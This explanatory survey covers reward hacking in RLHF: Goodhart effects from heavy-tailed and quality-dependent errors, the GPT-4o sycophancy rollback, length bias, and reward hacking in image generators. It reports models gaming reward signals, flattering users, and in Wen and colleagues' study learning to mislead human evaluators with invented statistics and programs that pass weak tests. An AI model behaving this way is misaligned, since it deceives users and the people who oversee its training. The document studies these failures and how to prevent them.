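The average size of the reward model's error on the starting policy's captions is only 0.01. But best-of-n draws $n$ captions and keeps one, so it can make a caption up to $n$ times as likely as it was, and the average size of the error can grow by up to the same factor. With 100 samples it can reach at most 1, and in the example it reaches 0.95. Theorists discuss this as a problem of *coverage*, meaning that low average error on one set of outputs is reassuring only if that set contains enough of the outputs that the optimised policy will favour. Reinforcement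 learning has no comparable limit, because repeated updates can make a caption a billion times as likely.

### Heavy tails

In the example, every overrated caption gets the same 10 points. If there is always a rarer caption with a much larger error, quality may never recover. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

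The normal distribution is light-tailed. Power laws, which describe many financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose average score is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

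The construction makes very rare, very high scores more common. For example, if an output from the starting policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a hundred raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Raising the frequency of scores above a million from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 100,000 also raises the average by about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a variance of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of over 112 nats.

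For a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, a small divergence permits only a small change in the average. If quality is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies therefore have a very high average score but almost no divergence and almost no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof does not require errors to be independent of quality. It applies to language models because they generate text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

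When the score $U$ is heavy-tailed, raising the weight $w$ of the KL penalty does not help. The optimal policy would reweight outputs by $e^{U/w}$, but the reweighted probabilities sum to infinity for every $w$, so no policy maximises the penalised objective. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence than to find the low-divergence policies, in which case quality may still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a chosen value, where they expect a policy to give up quality in exchange for more extreme errors and end up about as good as it started.

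They prove a similar result for keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Noise of this kind can therefore erase a gain, but it cannot explain outputs that end up worse than the starting policy's.

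When the tails are light and the error is independent of quality, training selects for quality just as it would without the error, because the weight $e^{(V+X)/w}$ is the product of $e^{V/w}$ and $e^{X/w}$. As the penalty shrinks, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores for the chat responses were roughly normal, but one outlier made its scores for the random strings harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling scored too highly. Using the best such string in 1 per cent of responses would have been an inefficient way to increase the reward, raising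 the average by only 0.026 for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A model with a finite number of possible inputs has a highest score and therefore no heavy tail, so the theorem can apply only as an approximation. The theorem also proves only that certain policies exist, and training may not find them. An output that the starting policy produces once in a billion tries will probably never appear in a training run unless earlier updates make it more common. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap distorts the objective where extreme values matter, as with a trading system's profits.

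### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, optimising harder should keep improving the outputs, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Features that earn an answer an undeservedly high score, such as confident padding, may also make it worse.

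Dependence can do damage even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for outputs whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but for those in between it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, because the errors reach further than quality does. Stricter selection cannot push average quality past 1 in the long run. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because outputs at the top of the middle band need the smallest errors to pass.)

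Independence is therefore the assumption that a real reward model is most likely to violate. Detecting a violation requires trusted quality ratings for high-scoring outputs, because measuring the tail of the model's scores cannot show it.

### Proxies that omit something

A proxy can also be wrong without any randomness. A caption reward, for instance, might count the objects a caption names but ignore whether it places them correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a world in which people value $L$ attributes, the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all $L$.

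Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With a starting point chosen for illustration, and attributes that cannot go below zero, optimisation proceeds like this:

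| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, which is worthwhile, but later it gives up a lot for small gains. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, the change in utility eventually became negative whichever two attributes the proxy included.

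In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, fully optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually takes utility below any given level. They assume that a large enough change to the world in any direction is impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns and rising costs usually ensure. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) They also assume that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result then holds for every choice of proxy attributes and every optimisation method.

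The conclusion is weaker for a captioning run, which differs from this mathematical model in three ways. An untrained policy wastes words, so it can name more objects and also describe their positions better before it has to trade one for the other. A learned reward model probably responds at least slightly to most things readers care about. A caption can also only get so bad, so the loss is bounded. The mathematical model still fits a policy that already uses its whole word budget and has to drop something to name another object.

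One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is seven times as high for revenue as for well-being. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small steps always raise true utility, as long as the system wastes no resources. The designers must choose a new proxy before the ranking changes, and stop when all sensitivities are equal, which happens here at 5 each. This is difficult because they need to know the sensitivities of attributes they left out, and they often left those out because they were hard to measure.

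### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy that leaves things out might still be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher reward to a list that the owner considers worse.

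This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen nine days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

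The reason is that expected reward is linear. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there, with later steps usually counting for less. If these frequencies are treated as the coordinates of a point, each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and wherever policies can vary freely in every direction, that step leads to another policy. For the same reason, it does not help to consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets still leave room for such a step.

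Useful unhackable proxies can exist for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always exists if at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy must match the true order of the policies, reverse it or rank them all equally.

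It is debatable how much this should worry developers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. The definition treats a tiny reversal the same as a disaster. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find most of these. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

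A training run also produces a limited number of policies, so it may never include a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. But the theorem for finite lists shows only that some safe proxy exists, and a developer who has trained a particular reward model has no reason to think it is such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues' result therefore rules out a general guarantee that imperfect proxies are safe, but it doesn't show how often they cause harm or how much.

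### The geometry of the fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) also represents policies as points to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, because no policy can take an action a negative number of times. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ.

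Suppose a person is walking across a field where the proxy increases fastest to the east and the true reward increases fastest in a direction 60 degrees north of east. Four steps east raise the proxy by 4 and the true reward by 2. The walker then reaches a wall running from north-west to south-east, and can now increase the proxy most by following the wall south-east. Four steps in that direction raise the proxy by 2.8 but lower the true reward by 1.0. The angle between the proxy and the true reward was the same throughout, but following the proxy did no harm until the wall changed the direction of travel.

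As optimisation continues, the policy meets more walls and the proxy rises more slowly with each step. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta$ a policy's point and $\lVert R \rVert$ the proxy's steepest possible slope, training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R \rVert$$

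In the field, the steepest slope is 1 and $\sin 60°$ is 0.87, so the threshold is 0.87. Walking east gives a slope of 1, so the walk continues until it reaches the wall. Following the wall gives a slope of 0.71, so the walk stops there. If we had known that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.5 and the walk could have continued safely along the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies increasingly distant from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

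In most of the experiments the true reward did not fall, but the rule could still stop training early. It guards against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, including the worst, even though further training would have helped for most of them. The rule therefore suits cases where a fall in the true reward would do much more harm than a missed gain. The 19.3 per cent figure applies to this mix of environments and random rewards, so we cannot treat it as the failure rate of reward models trained on human preferences.

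The rule would be hard to apply to a large language model. Each point would have a coordinate for every possible piece of text and next token, so developers could only estimate distances from samples. They would also need an upper limit on the angle $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from a small number of expert judgements, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

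### Small errors in long tasks

Even a proxy that is nearly right can have a completely different best policy from the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy rewards a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy adds a small reward, $M/20$, for each moment the agent spends in an intermediate state on the way to the goal.

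Suppose a full round trip takes 1,000 moments. An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns about $M/1000$ per moment. Under the proxy, an agent that stops at the intermediate state earns $M/20$ per moment, roughly fifty times as much. Optimising the proxy therefore produces an agent that never reaches the goal, even though the proxy's error in any one state is at most a twentieth of the main reward.

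The example applies only to tasks in which the agent can stay at the intermediate step and repeatedly collect the reward for it. This can't happen when a model writes one caption and receives one score, but it could if a model took many steps to examine a photograph and received a reward for each detail it zoomed in on as well as for the finished caption.

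## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because of its *sycophancy*, meaning that the model agreed with users or praised them when the situation called for something else. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Flattery can raise an answer's score while making the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this kind of dependence between error and quality was behind falling gold scores.

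OpenAI explained the episode in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

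### A new signal in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, among them better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its first statement, OpenAI described such ratings as a normal part of training, so the update may have created a new signal from data that was already in use.

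OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain in either statement what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had. In an invented example of how this could happen, a user with no savings plans to quit a job. The primary signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than 46 per cent of the weight. At 30 per cent, the frank reply still scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.55. If another change moves a further 20 per cent of the weight to a signal that gives the same scores as the thumbs signal, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, although neither change would have reversed the order by itself.

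OpenAI knew the dates, the added signal and the test results firsthand, but its explanation of the cause is conjecture. In its second statement, OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment". It had been firmer in its first statement, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would have tested the explanation, but neither statement reports such an experiment.

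OpenAI was least sure about memory. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later reported a broad effect in a different setting. They tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Past conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. These results make OpenAI's suspicion more plausible but don't confirm it, because ChatGPT's memory may present information differently.

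### Tests that measured approval again

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

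The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new reward signal already encouraged. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up by flattering people would probably do well on the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but training had not optimised for them, and in that respect they were closer to a gold reward.

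OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, to add sycophancy tests, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, but it gives users time to find out whether the advice was good. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a reply about quitting a job has usually not quit yet. The problem here is that the labels differ from what people want.

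*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows that users can give a more accurate model lower ratings. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to instruct one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and two others to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly disputed its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the unmodified model 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version received lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than any of the others.

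The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the unmodified model, so users penalised frankness more clearly than they rewarded extra flattery. Users may also have been reacting to a colder manner, since the prompt changed more than accuracy. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions, so these results do not show harm from the more agreeable versions.

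### Persuading people of wrong answers

In the summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges noticed when optimisation had gone too far. On harder tasks they may not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks with known answers, so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

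In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training.

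Wen and colleagues used PPO to train the models, which had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the models for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the students, who averaged 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

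| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. (The paper's abstract gives two of these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%. They are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 60 per cent.)

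The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model, but its outputs were harder to fault. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and for the trained model's programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics that people found convincing. Its wrong programs were less readable and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The starting model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but usually failed a student's first test.

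Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers. Gao and colleagues could not measure the effect of faulty labels in their simulations. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward imitated fallible people, and the policy learned tricks that also fooled real people. If the researchers had used hurried human approval as the gold reward, they would have seen steady improvement.

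The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit and on who judges, and Wen and colleagues varied neither. People given an hour per program might catch many of the errors, but nobody could afford to collect training data that way for long.

### Length as a shortcut

A policy can often exploit a reward model just by writing more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

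To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up 53 per cent of the gain on Stack and 27 per cent on RLCD, but only 2 per cent on WebGPT, where almost all of the gain came from answers getting longer.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content,

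$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one point better than the learned reward.

Language models simulating human annotators judged these comparisons and may have favoured long answers. Such a preference cannot fully explain the results, because keeping the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than training on the length formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the policy's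 win rate fell to 53 per cent.

Length is partly a sign of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. But reward models exaggerate the correlation. Longer answers were only slightly more likely to win in the comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the comparisons by length removed that correlation but also cut the model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, so the Stack votes contained a good deal of information besides length.

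The bias has outlasted several attempts to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward even in models that developers had trained to be free of it. (Captions can fail in either direction, shrinking under some rewards and growing under others.)

### What approval data gets right

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Agreeing with the user is also often the right response, since many users who state a fact are correct. To separate warranted agreement from flattery, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The model's grades matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

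They applied it to three large collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims, so these results suggest that people do not generally reward flattery.

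Cases where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims were an important exception to the averages. In these cases, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's result is probably the better guide to what OpenAI's new signal contained, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts, much as ChatGPT's users do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

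Other evidence traces much of sycophancy to earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through every stage and gave each version three sycophancy tests. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest later increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent over a period that included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rewarding checkable answers evidently did not prevent sycophancy on questions of opinion.

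These results weaken the claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but they do not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. None of the three models was trained on live ratings from hundreds of millions of users, and a tendency acquired early in training cannot by itself explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much more sycophantic than the previous one.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

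In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the unmodified GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views on 71.7 per cent of items in a survey about language research. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much lower figures for real conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The sycophancy rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not.

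The two sets of figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Even a single test can be hard to interpret. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used. It points out that the test changes the timing and strength of a user's objection together, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human perception.

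In response to its findings, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios for training, based on the ways people push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic does not claim that the new scenarios caused the drop, because much else changes between models. The test may also overstate the improvement, since it used conversations chosen because earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic in them. Users had shared those conversations through the thumbs buttons, so the ratings helped to find failures but were not used as the reward.

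If a judge model replaces users, its instructions can also favour agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that stressed values like supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer can also overcorrect. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

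## Image generators trained on preference scores

Developers often optimise text-to-image models, like chatbots, against reward models trained on people's preferences. This can make chatbots flattering, and it tends to push image generators towards strong colours and a cinematic look, sometimes at the expense of following the prompt.

### How an image gets a score

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Reinforcement learning has to make good outputs more probable, but nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The slightly cleaner image at each step is a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability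 has a simple formula. The reward comes only after the last step, and the update makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more probable. The method works with any score a program can compute, even the file size of the image. Later work mostly uses GRPO instead of the original update rule.

Black and colleagues used an aesthetic score as one of their rewards. The score came from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The predictor applies a linear formula to the numbers that represent an image in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The score does not depend on the prompt, so a beautiful image can score highly even if it does not match the prompt.

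Human-preference models take the prompt into account. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and ImageReward is built on BLIP, a similar network. Other rewards are rule-based. For example, an object detector can check whether the requested objects are present, and text recognition (OCR) can check whether a shop sign has the right letters.

Because a learned reward is a smooth function of the pixels, developers can also calculate which small changes to an image would raise its score and adjust the generator's weights accordingly, as in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023).

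Reward hacking can happen without training. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied methods that adjust only the starting noise for a single image and leave the generator unchanged. When an existing method used the aesthetic score as the reward for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring image with no fly. With darkness as the reward, it produced almost completely black images, and a white cat requested in the prompt disappeared.

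That method limited how far the noise could move, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Zhai and colleagues instead penalised an estimate of how far the distribution of finished images had moved. Their images had lower aesthetic scores on average, but human judges preferred them in 80.3 per cent of comparisons.

### What each reward produced

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of one generator, Janus-Pro. The rewards were HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; HPS and the detector together; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, though with HPS alone the scores began to collapse after about 1,200.

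| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, match to the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | The trained score | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear fall reported | Still saturated and unrealistic |

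Image generators trained on each reward made structural errors, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance, scoring the flawed image higher in 118 pairs. ImageReward was the most accurate of the existing rewards, at 68 per cent with ties counted as half.

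Grounding DINO failed differently, giving both images the same score in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it scored the clean image higher 46 times and the warped one higher 13 times. Training a generator on the detector's scores therefore does little to discourage warped objects, as long as they remain recognisable.

Despite these flaws, training sometimes helped overall. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images, HPS training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.55 to 0.47. The smaller model probably had more to gain from an imperfect reward because its images were much worse to begin with.

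### A reward for artefacts

Hong and colleagues then added a reward for images without artefacts. They asked an existing vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of the answer "no" as the score.

An automatic procedure optimised only the wording of the question. It started from a one-line question and about 200 images labelled as clean or flawed. In each round, it collected the model's mistakes, generated comments on what had gone wrong, used them to rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

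This reward favoured the clean image in 80 per cent of the 202 pairs. That figure would be too high if the wording had been tuned on some of the same images, so the results after training are better evidence. Adding the new reward to HPS raised the larger model's realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 before any training. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The match to the prompt improved slightly but stayed just below its value before training. Both the reward and the benchmark rely on vision-language models, so they could miss the same artefacts.

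### Penalising only suspicious images

Developers can also stop training before quality collapses, but this does not address the causes of reward hacking, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out. The usual KL penalty holds back every image, even those that deserve their high scores. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty only where a high score looks suspicious.

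They score each image with the trained reward and with two other reward models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score, its suspicion value is

$$U = w_{\text{trained}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}}\right)$$

Suppose the trained reward is text recognition, and an image of a storefront scores higher than 95 per cent of its batch on that reward, 40 per cent on the aesthetic score and 30 per cent on ImageReward. The average of the last two is 0.35, so the image's $U$ is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$, about a tenth of the batch.

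The reference policy also changes during training. Once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference, or after a fixed number of steps, the current policy becomes the new reference. This keeps the penalty from growing until it halts progress, but the penalty then limits only how fast the policy moves, not its total distance from the original model.

To keep the images varied, the method multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between the image and its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on features from a separate vision model. An advantage of 1.5 with a distance of 0.3 becomes 0.45, while a near-duplicate's advantage falls almost to zero. The method leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual doesn't reduce the penalty for a bad image.

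He and colleagues also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation, a step that can amplify noise in the reward. This change alone helped only a little. Before training on text recognition, the model scored 9.70 on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. After training, it scored 8.11 with the division and 8.32 without it.

They tested the full method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rules as rewards: text recognition, and GenEval, which checks such things as the number, colour and position of objects. PickScore, CLIPScore (CLIP's measure of how well an image matches a text) and HPSv3 played no part in training:

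| Training | Trained score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, penalty on all images | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
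| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

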